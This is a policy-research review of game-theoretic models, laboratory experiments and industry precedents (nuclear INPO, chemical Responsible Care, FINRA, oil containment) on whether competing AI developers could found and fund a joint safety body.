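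Han and colleagues call this side effect over-regulation, but whether that term fits depends heavily on who suffers from a disaster. In their model, only the company that took the risk loses anything, so a 30% chance of disaster can look like a reasonable gamble. It would look much less reasonable if the disaster also hurt the public or destroyed the rival's business. Counting those losses would shrink the range of conditions in which penalties do harm.

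### Voluntary commitments

To punish unsafe development only where it is harmful, a regulator would have to know in advance the risk of disaster and how much faster developers can go by skipping precautions. Regulators rarely know such things about a new technology, and by the time they do, it may be too widespread to control. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) therefore presents a model in which companies decide whether to be subject to punishment.

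Before the race, each company can offer to play safe in every round. The commitment takes effect only if both agree, and joining carries a fee in each round. If a company signs and then plays unsafe, either its partner or an outside institution slows it down as a penalty. A partner that imposes the penalty also loses some speed. A company that doesn't sign can take risks without punishment, but companies using the main committed strategies also play unsafe against it. Signing therefore never obliges a company to play safe alone, which is the risk that worries Askell and colleagues.

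Commitments spread at only some levels of disaster risk. When the risk was low, companies that openly refused to sign took over. In the lower part of the dilemma range, companies that signed, played safe and punished partners that cheated did best. At higher risks, companies played safe without signing anything.

The results depended heavily on punishment slowing the cheat a lot and the punisher only a little. In one case, punishment cut the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7. When punishing slowed the punisher by 1 instead, the punisher stopped altogether and some cheats survived. Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing, although halving its penalty from 1 to 0.5 made companies less safe in the dilemma range.

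Han and colleagues define the joining fee but report results only for different penalties. The earlier figures give a rough idea of how large a fee companies could afford. At a 60% disaster risk, two companies that keep their commitment each earn 51 a round before the fee, against 31 if both stay out and cut corners, so they gain from signing if the fee is below about 20. That limit is twenty times the cost of the safety precautions, but only because the prize is so large. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) reviews commitments in more general cooperation games. Commitments worked when the benefit of cooperation justified the cost of arranging them, especially if the proposer insisted on splitting that cost. Compensation for a broken promise had to be large enough to drive out those who signed in bad faith.

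The argument for preferring commitments to blanket penalties is that they penalize cheats but leave honest risk-takers alone where taking risks is beneficial. This is an advantage when a failure harms only the company that took the risk, but if it harms everyone, a company that takes the risk openly is just as dangerous as one that conceals it.

### Do heavier penalties keep companies away?

A company might refuse to join a scheme because it fears the penalties. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) comes closest to testing this, though its model has two firms choosing between technologies rather than racing to build AI. Firms pay to enter an agreement, and an institution with a limited budget rewards those that keep it or punishes those that break it. A larger budget improved coordination under both approaches, so heavier punishment did not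 reduce coordination overall. Rewards improved coordination more than punishment at every budget, and their advantage was especially clear when the budget was small.

Ogbo and colleagues connect this result to earlier research in which sanctions deterred people from taking part when compliance was uncertain. Neither their model nor Han and colleagues' model of commitments includes the possibility that the institution punishes an innocent member, which is one likely reason for people to fear joining. A developer that could be penalized because an auditor misread a test would have reason to stay out even if it meant to comply.

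Paying companies just for joining does not reliably improve coordination. In one of Ogbo and colleagues' two cases, coordination under the reward scheme fell steadily as the institution shifted its budget from rewarding compliance to rewarding joining. A bonus for signing also goes to firms that intend to cheat. This is a reason for a joint safety body to offer benefits that depend on good conduct, such as continued access to threat reports, rather than a discount on the entry fee.

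Companies may want binding rules. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general-purpose model and another that adapts it for a particular use. In some cases, minimum safety standards raised both safety and the two companies' profits, because neither company could otherwise guarantee that it would keep an agreement. But under a weak standard, the first company sometimes cut its own safety investment, which left the product less safe than it would have been with no regulation.

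### One careful company against a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a rule for all companies could add to one company's restraint. In its model, three companies choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at one company destroys the business of all three, and a company that reaches the second kind of AI earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize.

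In the main scenario, the racing companies devote 50% of their computing power to this research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that maximised their combined payoff would cut the share to 0.06%, practically a halt. They would then take 69 months to finish, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. If only one company cut its research that far, its rivals would reduce their share from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall by 18 percentage points to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule.

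A racing company accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers cumulative hazard, a measure of accumulated risk, by about 0.083. The three companies acting together would accept it for a reduction of 0.0025. The prize explains most of the difference, because waiting lowers a company's odds of winning it, and that loss accounts for about 0.075 of the company's figure. A voluntary promise to slow down would not hold, because each company would gain by speeding up again.

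Better safety work reduces the risk less than one might expect. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every company devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, racing companies increase their research share to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. Gan therefore argues that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, would not slow the race. The voluntary agreement provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

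These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of competition so that racing companies would devote half their computing power to research, so the model is not independent evidence that competition drives real companies this hard. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. That is still a large improvement, but the reduction is 21 percentage points instead of 69.

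### Restraint without an enforcer

Two rival developers might be able to hold back without any outside body if each expects that speeding up would lead the other to resume racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any time. Disaster, which ends both firms' profits, becomes possible once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of what safety research can handle.

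Whether restraint can last depends on the effective risk of disaster and three other quantities: the rate α at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, the rate β at which that profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows, and the speed g of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible development. If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between these two thresholds, either a safe pace or constant racing can persist. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, this middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. In this range, both firms would prefer mutual restraint but neither can bring it about alone, which is the assurance game that Bates described.

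Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If firms see each other's models only on release, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts. When the risk is low enough, restraint fails even if firms see everything quickly, and when it is high enough, restraint can last despite long delays. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint survives only if the delay is short enough, so money spent on verification would matter most there. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by having an outside evaluator, such as the non-profit METR, follow their internal research.

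An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that cannot restart once they stop. If detection is slow, both may race until disaster is certain, because a rival would learn of a stop too late to stop in response. But faster detection also means that firms lose less by waiting for the other side to stop first. At middling levels of trust, increasing transparency can therefore prevent an early stop at first, and make one possible again only when transparency increases further.

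These results contradict Armstrong and colleagues less directly than they seem to, because Armstrong's teams learn how strong their rivals are but cannot respond to what they do, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a breach. A joint body might get some of the benefit without the danger if its inspectors confirmed that members were keeping to a limit but did not publish the capabilities of members' unreleased models.

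### Few players, known payoffs and a ready-made enforcer

It is reasonable to assume that a race to develop frontier AI has few competitors, but not that it has only two identical ones. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a two-player race but acknowledges that the real one may include private companies and smaller states. An extra competitor can matter a lot. In Gan's model, two companies race with a 53% chance of catastrophe, three with 75%, and four or five with 81%. An agreement among most developers could leave out the company that sets the pace for the rest.

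The players in these models also know what they stand to gain and lose, whereas real developers disagree about the chance of disaster. In Han and colleagues' example, a company that puts it at 30% and one that puts it at 60% would disagree about whether there is a problem to solve. People also don't behave like companies that are always safe or always unsafe. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A scheme's weaker members may therefore be the most likely to break it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a similar game to more than two companies, but with language models as the players.

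The models' largest omission is how the enforcer would be created and funded. Han and colleagues' outside institution already exists and costs the companies nothing to set up. Ogbo and colleagues give theirs a budget without specifying who supplies it, and Gan's common rule binds everyone from the start. Fudenberg and Koh's model requires no enforcer, but someone still has to pay for the evaluators who make cheating visible. The joining fee in the commitment model comes closest to an upfront investment, but it is a charge for using a system that somebody else has built. The models can therefore suggest what an institution would be worth, but not whether companies would found one despite free riding and discounting.

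They also leave out how long it takes to set up an institution. The dangerous period in Gan's main scenario lasts 18 months, while the Frontier Model Forum spent 20 months working on its information-sharing agreement. Companies that waited for the period to begin before starting talks could still be negotiating when it ended.

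## Laboratory experiments on founding shared institutions

Most models of an AI race include an enforcer from the start. Experimental economists have studied how people create one, by paying volunteers to play public goods games in which players first decide whether to set up an institution. The volunteers are mostly students, and they typically earn the equivalent of €10 to €25.

### Joining, voting and contributing

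Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, ran an experiment at the University of Amsterdam with 164 people, who earned €23.90 on average. Players stayed in the same groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round every player received 20 points, to keep or to contribute to a common project. Each contributed point paid 0.4 points to every player in one version and 0.65 in another. Some groups could only contribute or not. The others could first found an organisation, in three stages:

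1. **Join or stay out.** Each player states whether they are willing to join an organisation whose members must contribute all 20 points.
2. **Vote.** The willing players learn how many of them there are and vote on whether to go ahead. A single "no" stops the organisation.
3. **Contribute.** If the vote passes, members automatically contribute everything and split a cost of 2 points. Everyone else contributes as much or as little as they like.

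Outsiders enjoy the project without paying for it. The table gives earnings in the 0.4 version if they contribute nothing.

| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 36 |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44 |
| 4 | 31.5 | – |

If players cared only about their own earnings, three would accept an organisation without the fourth, because each would earn 23.3 instead of 20, but each would prefer to be the fourth. In the 0.65 version, two members are enough to make an organisation worthwhile.

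Players founded an organisation 43% of the time in the 0.4 version and 61% of the time in the 0.65 version. Contrary to the prediction, most of these organisations included all four players (83% and 68%). In the 0.4 version, the chance to found one raised average contributions from 5.0 points to 10.6. Without that chance, contributions fell from 12.4 points in the first round to 0.7 in the last. In the 0.65 version, average contributions rose much less, from 12.4 to 14.1, and the difference was not statistically significant, because people contributed a good deal even without the option.

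The most common obstacle was a player who stayed out. When all four joined, the vote passed 69% of the time in the 0.4 version and 91% in the 0.65 version. When only three joined, it passed 23% and 37% of the time, although all three would have gained. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the rejections to fairness, since members dislike earning 23.3 while an outsider earns 44. Consistent with this, players rejected three-member organisations less often in the 0.65 version, where they gave up more earnings by doing so. Confusion does not explain the rejections well, because players who joined mostly expected everyone else to join too.

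Fairness may not be the whole explanation. When no organisation formed, players in the 0.4 version still contributed 4.2 points on average, which left each with about 22.5 points. A player who voted down a three-member organisation therefore gave up less than one point on average, and might persuade the outsider to join next time.

### When the group grows

Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) repeated the experiment with groups of four, eight and twelve in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*. The 308 students played 20 rounds online in 2020 and earned €11.63 on average. Each student received 10 points per round, and the experimenters multiplied contributions by 2.4 and divided the result equally among the group. Each member of an institution paid 1 point for it. At every group size, members gained once half the group had joined, so the institution's profitability could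 not explain any difference in results between group sizes.

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which an institution formed | 39% | 15% | 11% |
| Proposals that everyone joined | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Votes that passed when everyone joined | 61% | 86% | 60% |
| Votes that passed when at least three-quarters joined, but not all | 44% | 11% | 13% |
| Average contribution, out of 10 points | 6.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

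Larger groups failed partly because they were more likely to include someone who would block the institution. At every group size, about a fifth of players always voted against an institution that left a few people out, though nearly all of them voted in favour when everyone joined. The vote had to be unanimous, so one such player was enough to block it. If each player has a one-in-five chance of being an objector, the chance of having no objectors is 51% among three willing players, 21% among seven and 9% among eleven.

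In larger groups, a failed vote also put less pressure on outsiders to join. When a vote failed after most of the group had joined, 45% of outsiders in groups of four joined in the next round, compared with 28% in groups of eight and twelve.

This is a problem for an industry with a few leaders and a growing number of followers. If the leaders care only about one another's conduct, their situation resembles the four-player game and they have a fair chance of agreeing. As followers catch up, leaders have more reason to resent them for staying out, but bringing them in means winning more votes. Leaders who want a body that needs everyone's consent would therefore do better to found it while few companies matter. They would also need to accept that some companies will stay outside at first, which many players in these experiments refused to do.

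The unanimity rule matters a great deal. Detemple and Kosfeld doubt that majority voting would solve the problem, because groups often have no authority that could bind the minority. They point out that the Paris climate agreement relies on voluntary targets instead of formal enforcement, while the European emissions trading system can use majority votes because it rests on existing institutions. But AI developers could also let objectors leave and then proceed without them. If eleven of twelve players were willing to join and two of them then left, the remaining nine would still earn 17 points each, compared with 10 if nobody contributed. The danger is that each departure gives someone else a reason to object.

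Outsiders in these games earn more than members but don't take any of the members' earnings. A developer that stays out of a safety agreement may take customers from those that join, so real companies could be even less willing to tolerate outsiders than the students in these experiments were.

### Who pays into the punishment fund

In Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment, the rules forced members to contribute. *The evolution of sanctioning institutions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2015) examined whether players would pay for enforcement themselves. The experimenters divided 238 first-year students in Vienna into 18 groups of 12 to 14, which played 50 rounds of a "Mutual Aid" game. A contribution cost 1 unit, which the experimenters tripled and divided among the other participants. A unit was worth 10 cents, and everyone received at least €10.

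Before each round, players chose between a game without punishment, one with peer punishment, one with pool punishment, and sitting out for a small fixed payment. In the pool game, a player could pay 0.5 units into a punishment fund in advance, and each payment raised the fine on offenders by 1 unit. In nine groups, the fund fined only players who gave no mutual aid. In the other nine, it also fined second-order free riders, who gave aid but left others to pay for the fund.

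Whether the fund survived depended largely on whether it fined second-order free riders. Six of the nine groups with these fines settled on pool punishment, while none of the nine groups without them did. With the fines, the share of players choosing the pool game rose from 36% in the first round to 63% in the last. Without them, it fell from 31% to 19%. Players contributed in 88% of decisions with the fines and 49% without them.

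These results agree with Sigmund and colleagues' model, although peer punishment persisted more than Zhang and colleagues had expected. Three groups in each half of the experiment settled on peer punishment. When the fund fined second-order free riders, players in the peer and pool games earned almost the same amount (4.49 and 4.46 units a round).

Groups of 12 to 14 succeeded in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, while most of Detemple and Kosfeld's groups of 8 and 12 failed. Two of the differences between the experiments seem especially important. Zhang and colleagues' players never had to agree unanimously, because each could enter the pool game individually. Those who stayed out also got none of the aid that participants gave one another, so the aid worked as a club good. A joint safety body could copy both features for its threat reports, but not for a slowdown, which would benefit outsiders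 too.

### A fee for the right to sanction

In *An individualistic approach to institution formation in public good games*, Ramalingam, Godoy and colleagues (2016), a team led from the University of East Anglia, tested whether people would pay for the power to punish. Students at the University of Essex played 20 rounds of a public good game in groups of four and earned £12.35 on average. Each player received 20 tokens a round. In some groups, players chose individually before contributing whether to acquire the right to fine others afterwards, and everyone learned how many had done so. Fining someone cost the punisher 1 token for every 3 taken from the target.

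| Right to fine others | Players with the right, on average | Group contribution, out of 80 | Group earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has it | 0 | 31 | 111 |
| Everyone has it automatically | 4 | 60 | 112 |
| Free to anyone who wants it | 2.4 | 61 | 121 |
| Costs 1 token a round | 1.6 | 44 | 101 |
| Costs 5 tokens a round | 0.4 | 40 | 108 |

The right raised contributions as much when players could choose it for free as when everyone had it, even though fewer than two-thirds chose it. A fee of 1 token, worth less than 2 pence, removed most of that gain. When the fee was 5 tokens, very few players bought the right, but contributions were only slightly lower than with the 1-token fee.

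The fee also changed whom players fined. When the right was free, players mainly fined those who contributed less than average. When it cost a token, they fined generous players almost as often as stingy ones, and players who had just been fined became more likely to buy the right in the next round. Ramalingam and colleagues interpret this as blind revenge, since players could not tell who had fined them.

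A joint safety body could avoid this problem by funding inspections from membership fees. If companies had to pay to file complaints, careful ones might leave it to others, while those with a grudge would still file. However, the experiment concerns individuals who punish at their own discretion, and professional inspectors would have less opportunity for revenge.

### Fixed costs and formal rules

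Groups can also vote for a set of rules that applies to everyone. In *State or Nature?*, Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2014) let students at Brown University choose between two systems. Under formal sanctions, the group set a fine in advance for each point a member kept or contributed, and the computer imposed it. Under informal sanctions, members decided after each round whether to fine one another at their own expense. Groups of five played for 24 rounds, held up to six majority votes, and earned an average of $24.50 per person. A player earned 20 points a round if nobody contributed and 40 if everybody did.

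Groups chose formal sanctions in 75 of 87 votes (86%) when the sanctions had no fixed cost, but in only 27 of 96 (28%) when they cost each member 5 points a round, a quarter of the 20-point gain from full cooperation. Standard theory predicts that groups would adopt them in both cases, since even after paying the fixed cost, each member would be 15 points a round better off than if nobody contributed.

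Voters had good reason to reject a formal system that cost 5 points. It could never give a player more than 35 points a round on average, while groups that used informal sanctions improved with practice, from average earnings of 31.1 points a round in their first four-round phase to 36.6 in their last. Groups that chose formal sanctions generally used them well. About 98% of their decisions fined the points that players kept for themselves, and most set the highest available rate.

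Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *Self-Organization for Collective Action*, ran a similar experiment with other fixed costs. Most groups adopted formal sanctions that were large enough to deter free riding and cost about 10% of the possible gain, according to the working-paper version. Together, the two experiments suggest that support drops once the fixed cost reaches somewhere between 10% and 25% of the possible gain, although they took place in different countries and used slightly different rules.

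AI developers would probably find informal sanctions harder to use than these students did. Every player saw exactly what the others had contributed, whereas a developer may not know whether a rival has skipped a safety test. If developers cannot observe one another well enough to punish violations, a formal system could be worth a much higher fixed cost than the students were willing to pay.

The closest experiment to founding a costly institution comes from the same group of economists. In *Civic Engagement, the Leverage Effect and the Accountable State*, players could create a central system of sanctions only if they first took voluntary, costly actions. Players kept up a high level of effort when its cost was low relative to the benefits, although standard theory predicts no effort at all. Kamei, Putterman and Tyran call this a leverage effect, because modest willingness to cooperate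 produces a system with much larger benefits. Contact within small subgroups also helped.

This seems to conflict with the damage that a tiny fee did in Ramalingam and colleagues' experiment. The difference may be due to what the money bought. Ramalingam's players bought a personal power that they could use on anyone, including the group's most generous members. The players in *Civic Engagement* helped create a system for everyone, as did Kosfeld and colleagues' players, who accepted a small cost when all four joined.

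### Benefits that arrive after weeks or decades

In all these games, players see the results of cooperation within minutes. Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues varied this delay in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (2013). Groups had to raise enough money to meet a shared target, which represented preventing dangerous climate change. If they failed, they ran a high risk of losing an additional sum. Players could immediately keep any money they held back, but the reward for cooperating came one day, seven weeks or several decades later, according to Edge's *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation*.

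Seven of ten groups reached the target when the reward came the next day. All eleven groups failed when the money would go into planting trees, with the benefits coming decades later. A seven-week delay had a weaker effect.

The decades version changed more than the date of the benefit, so its result doesn't show that no group will pay for a benefit decades away. The benefit also went to many more people, most of them outside the experiment, and it came in a different form from the cash in the other versions, as the Long Now Foundation notes. Players may have held back because they cared little about trees or strangers, rather than because of the wait. The seven-week version isolates the effect of delay much better.

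An AI safety body would fall between these cases. Its members might wait several years, as in the earlier example of returns in years 3 to 7, but they would receive some of the benefit themselves. Students may also be more impatient than companies. A company with a discount rate of 30% a year would value a payment seven weeks away only about 3.5% less than an immediate one, which should rarely change its decision.

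In the Max Planck Society's release *People don't put a high value on climate protection*, Jochem Marotzke, one of the experimenters, argued that pointing to the benefits for future generations is not enough. The release concludes that people need short-term incentives to invest. A joint safety body could provide some of these incentives by starting with threat reports.

### From students to companies

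The main strength of these experiments is that they can identify causes. Zhang and colleagues changed whom the fund could fine and kept everything else the same, so that rule very probably explains why one set of groups adopted the fund and the other did not. Researchers who compare real industries can rarely isolate one factor this way, because an industry with twelve firms also differs from one with four in its technology, history and regulators.

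The experiments are a poor guide to how often companies would found an institution, because their small stakes could bias the results in either direction. A student who rejects an unfair deal gives up a few cents. A company might give up millions, so it could be more willing to accept a deal that favours an outsider. But its executives answer to shareholders, who may object more strongly than a student would to helping a rival get ahead.

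Secrecy would almost certainly make cooperation harder for AI developers than it was in the laboratory, where players could join without revealing anything valuable and could not secretly break a commitment. Kosfeld and colleagues also ran a version in which members could hold back their points and receive a penalty. Players learned more slowly, but the results were otherwise similar. The computer still detected every violation, which no inspector of AI companies could promise to do.

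The players were also students in one city, and none of them answered to a government. Developers in rival states may be unable to join the same body, however much they would gain, because their governments could forbid them to share information or accept foreign inspectors.

The players also chose from a menu of institutions that the experimenters had designed, and a vote put one into effect immediately. They had many chances to learn. Zhang and colleagues gave their players 25 practice rounds before the 50 that counted. In Kosfeld and colleagues' 0.4 version, when all four players joined, the vote passed only about half the time in the first ten rounds but 94% of the time in the last five. Developers may get only one or two attempts at founding a joint body, so the early rounds probably predict their chances better than the later ones.

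## The record of joint safety bodies in other industries

Utilities, chemical companies, stockbrokers, oil producers and chipmakers have had to design and pay for their own joint bodies and bear the consequences. Four of the five bodies in the table deal with safety or misconduct. The fifth, SEMATECH, did research and is included because the US government paid about half of its costs.

| Body | What prompted it | Who pays, and how much | Time before it worked | What enforces its rules | Measured effect |
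|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | Utilities: $11 million in 1980, $99 million in 2010 | Trial inspections within months, real authority after about nine years | Chief executives, an insurer and the federal regulator | Risk of unplanned shutdowns fell by half, but regulation also tightened |
| Responsible Care | Bhopal chemical leak, 1984 | Each company pays for its own compliance | Several years | Peer pressure and the threat of expulsion | Members cut pollution more slowly than non-members |
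| FINRA | Stock market crash of 1929 and later reforms | Brokerage firms: over $1 billion a year | Its predecessor registered a year after the enabling law | Fines and bans, under a federal agency | No comparison group, because membership is compulsory |
| Marine Well Containment Company | Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 | Four oil companies pledged $1 billion | About seven months for a first system | Drilling permits that require a containment plan | Only a blowout would show it |
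| SEMATECH | Loss of chip sales to Japan in the 1980s | Members and the government: about $200 million a year | Several years | Little to enforce | Members spent less on research overall |

### Nuclear power

The core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979. US utilities founded a joint safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), that December. Its chairman told federal regulators the following year that utilities had seen the need for such a body within two months of the accident (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1980). By March 1980 INPO had 36 staff, 11 of them on loan from utilities, and two teams making trial inspections. Every US utility that operated or was building a nuclear plant had joined by the end of 1980.

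Before the accident the utilities had kept largely to themselves. Afterwards they understood that one badly run plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. They also had a regulator to worry about, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was considering stricter rules while the industry organised itself, as the National Academies recount. Shared danger can also encourage concealment. When the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge, and other plant owners pressed them to settle, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

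The Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual* gives the fullest account of how INPO works. The presidential commission investigated the Deepwater Horizon spill and wanted a similar body for the oil industry. It describes teams of about 20 people who inspect each site every two years. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. They spend two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two more on the report. INPO shares useful lessons with every plant without naming the site.

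The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president meets privately with the utilities' chief executives and reveals every grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 has to explain it at the meeting, and a plant that receives a 5 has to shut down. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulates only the plants that received a 1. Because the chief executives see every grade, they know whose plant endangers the rest, and they sometimes lend staff to help fix it.

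INPO took years to show that it could act against a member. In December 1984 its inspectors began reporting serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep on the job. INPO wrote letters and scheduled more inspections, and its concerns led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to shut the plant down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's proposed recovery plan. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, more than eight years after INPO's founding. Peer pressure worked in this case with the help of a regulator that could close the plant.

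Utilities also depend on INPO for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by its policyholders, covers damage and lost power at their own sites and charges plants less if INPO rates them highly. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and none has tried. INPO can also suspend a member that refuses to fix a problem, which would make insurance harder to get, but it had never needed to, according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). The founders planned such a link from the start, telling regulators in 1980 that INPO would certify which utilities qualified for insurance against the cost of replacement power after an accident.

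Utilities pay dues to INPO according to how many sites and reactors they own. INPO's 2010 budget of $99 million was a little under $1 million for each of the country's 104 reactors. INPO's Jeff Place told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that restarting a plant after even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. If INPO prevents one such shutdown per reactor every ten years or so, it roughly pays for itself, even without counting the value of avoiding a meltdown. A utility receives that saving whether or not other utilities improve, so it has less reason to free ride than the players in a public goods game.

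David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, measured how much plants improved. They examined 5,349 operating periods at 47 plants from 1976 to 1991 and estimated the risk of an unplanned reactor shutdown. Such shutdowns usually follow a malfunction or an operator's mistake, and a sudden one strains the equipment. They adjusted their estimates for the time since a plant's last refuelling and the length of its previous outage.

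The average risk was 20% lower in 1980–85 than in 1976–79, and by 1986–91 it was 49% below the 1976–79 level. Plants normally improve fastest when they are young, so ageing alone is unlikely to explain why progress sped up in the second decade. The faster progress is consistent with a slow programme of training, inspection and new control rooms. The worst plants improved most. Of the 15 with the highest initial risk, 12 had statistically significant reductions, compared with 3 of the 15 with the lowest.

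The study cannot show how much of this was due to INPO, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also inspected more often after the accident, demanded more detailed reports and kept several plants shut for years. Unplanned shutdowns are also an imperfect measure of danger. By that measure, the surviving reactor at Three Mile Island had the lowest risk of all 47 plants before the accident, although it had the same valve flaw as the one that melted.

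Dale Klein, then a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, attributed much of the industry's improvement to INPO, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Commissioner Dale E. Klein of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009). The agency's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho in 2026 that INPO's reviews were far more intrusive than the government's own. These are informed opinions, but both men led an agency that shares the credit for the improvement and relies on INPO's work. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether a body can be impartial when the companies it inspects pay for it.

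INPO is now having trouble recruiting. Camacho reported that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors has joined INPO's supplier programme. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to rules that INPO developed for much larger plants. These start-ups have not yet saved any money through INPO, and few have been through an accident that hurt their business.

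### Chemicals

In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical industry launched Responsible Care the next year, and the programme later spread to more than 50 countries. Members promise to improve their health, safety and environmental performance. The American industry association can expel a company that breaks the rules, but research cited by the Oil Spill Commission suggests that pressure from executives of leading firms has mattered more than formal penalties.

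That pressure does not seem to have reduced pollution. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used government records of toxic releases from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s to compare American members with other chemical companies. Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can join for the reputation and then do little.

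One weakness of their comparison is that companies were not assigned to the programme at random, and a company that expected trouble with its pollution may have had more reason to join. Accidents also matter, as well as toxic releases. In two studies published in 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that members' plants released more toxic pollution than comparable plants but had fewer accidents. One possible reason is that an explosion damages the owner's plant, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution.

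INPO also relies on peer pressure, but its members' executives see the grades that inspectors give each plant after spending two weeks there. In the years King and Lenox studied, chemical companies mostly assessed themselves, so an executive who wanted to confront a careless rival had little evidence.

### Stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) supervises American brokerage firms. It is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own industry. Some proposals for AI use it as a template. FINRA grew out of the financial reforms that followed the crash of 1929. A 1938 law let brokers form associations to police themselves under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees securities markets. The first association registered in 1939, and in 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York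 Stock Exchange to become FINRA.

Almost any firm that trades securities for the public has to join FINRA. It charges members based on their revenue, the number of people they register and the volume of certain trades, so large firms pay the most. It writes rules, licenses brokers, examines firms and brings disciplinary cases. It can fine a firm or bar a person from the industry for life.

A private body with power over a company's survival needs a public body to check it. The SEC backs FINRA's powers and also limits them. It must approve most of FINRA's rules, it inspects FINRA, and it hears appeals from firms and brokers that FINRA has punished. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

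Compulsory membership prevents players from staying out, which was the main obstacle in Detemple and Kosfeld's experiment. It also solves the problem of funding enforcement, because a firm that refuses to pay for inspectors cannot keep its customers. Compulsory membership came from Congress rather than from an agreement among the brokers. Congress gave them the framework and later made it practically impossible to stay outside.

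It is hard to tell how much misconduct FINRA prevents, since there is no similar group of firms outside it to compare. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, used FINRA's public records and found that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those who committed it lost their jobs, but many found new ones in the industry within a year. FINRA's records made this pattern visible but evidently did not stop other firms from hiring these advisers.

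A voluntary scheme for larger financial firms did much worse. In 2004 the SEC let the biggest investment banks assess their own risks. The Oil Spill Commission notes that the SEC's chairman called the scheme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008, after Bear Stearns and others had misjudged the danger of falling house prices.

### Oil

The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people, and its well leaked for almost three months because nobody had equipment ready to seal it. In July, while oil was still flowing, four of the five largest oil companies founded the Marine Well Containment Company. They pledged $1 billion, about a hundred times the Frontier Model Forum's research allocation, to build a system that could start moving within 24 hours and collect up to 100,000 barrels a day.

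A first version of the containment equipment was ready in February 2011. The founders could move quickly because they were buying equipment, some of it adapted from the spill response, and did not have to inspect one another or share many secrets. They also needed the equipment to resume deepwater drilling, which federal officials had halted. When officials allowed drilling again, they required companies to show that they could contain a blowout.

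Companies outside the group can use the system if they sign a contract and pay. Containment is therefore a club good, at least for the oil companies, and free riding is much less of a problem. Smaller producers worried about the price, and many turned to a cheaper, lower-capacity system from the contractor Helix.

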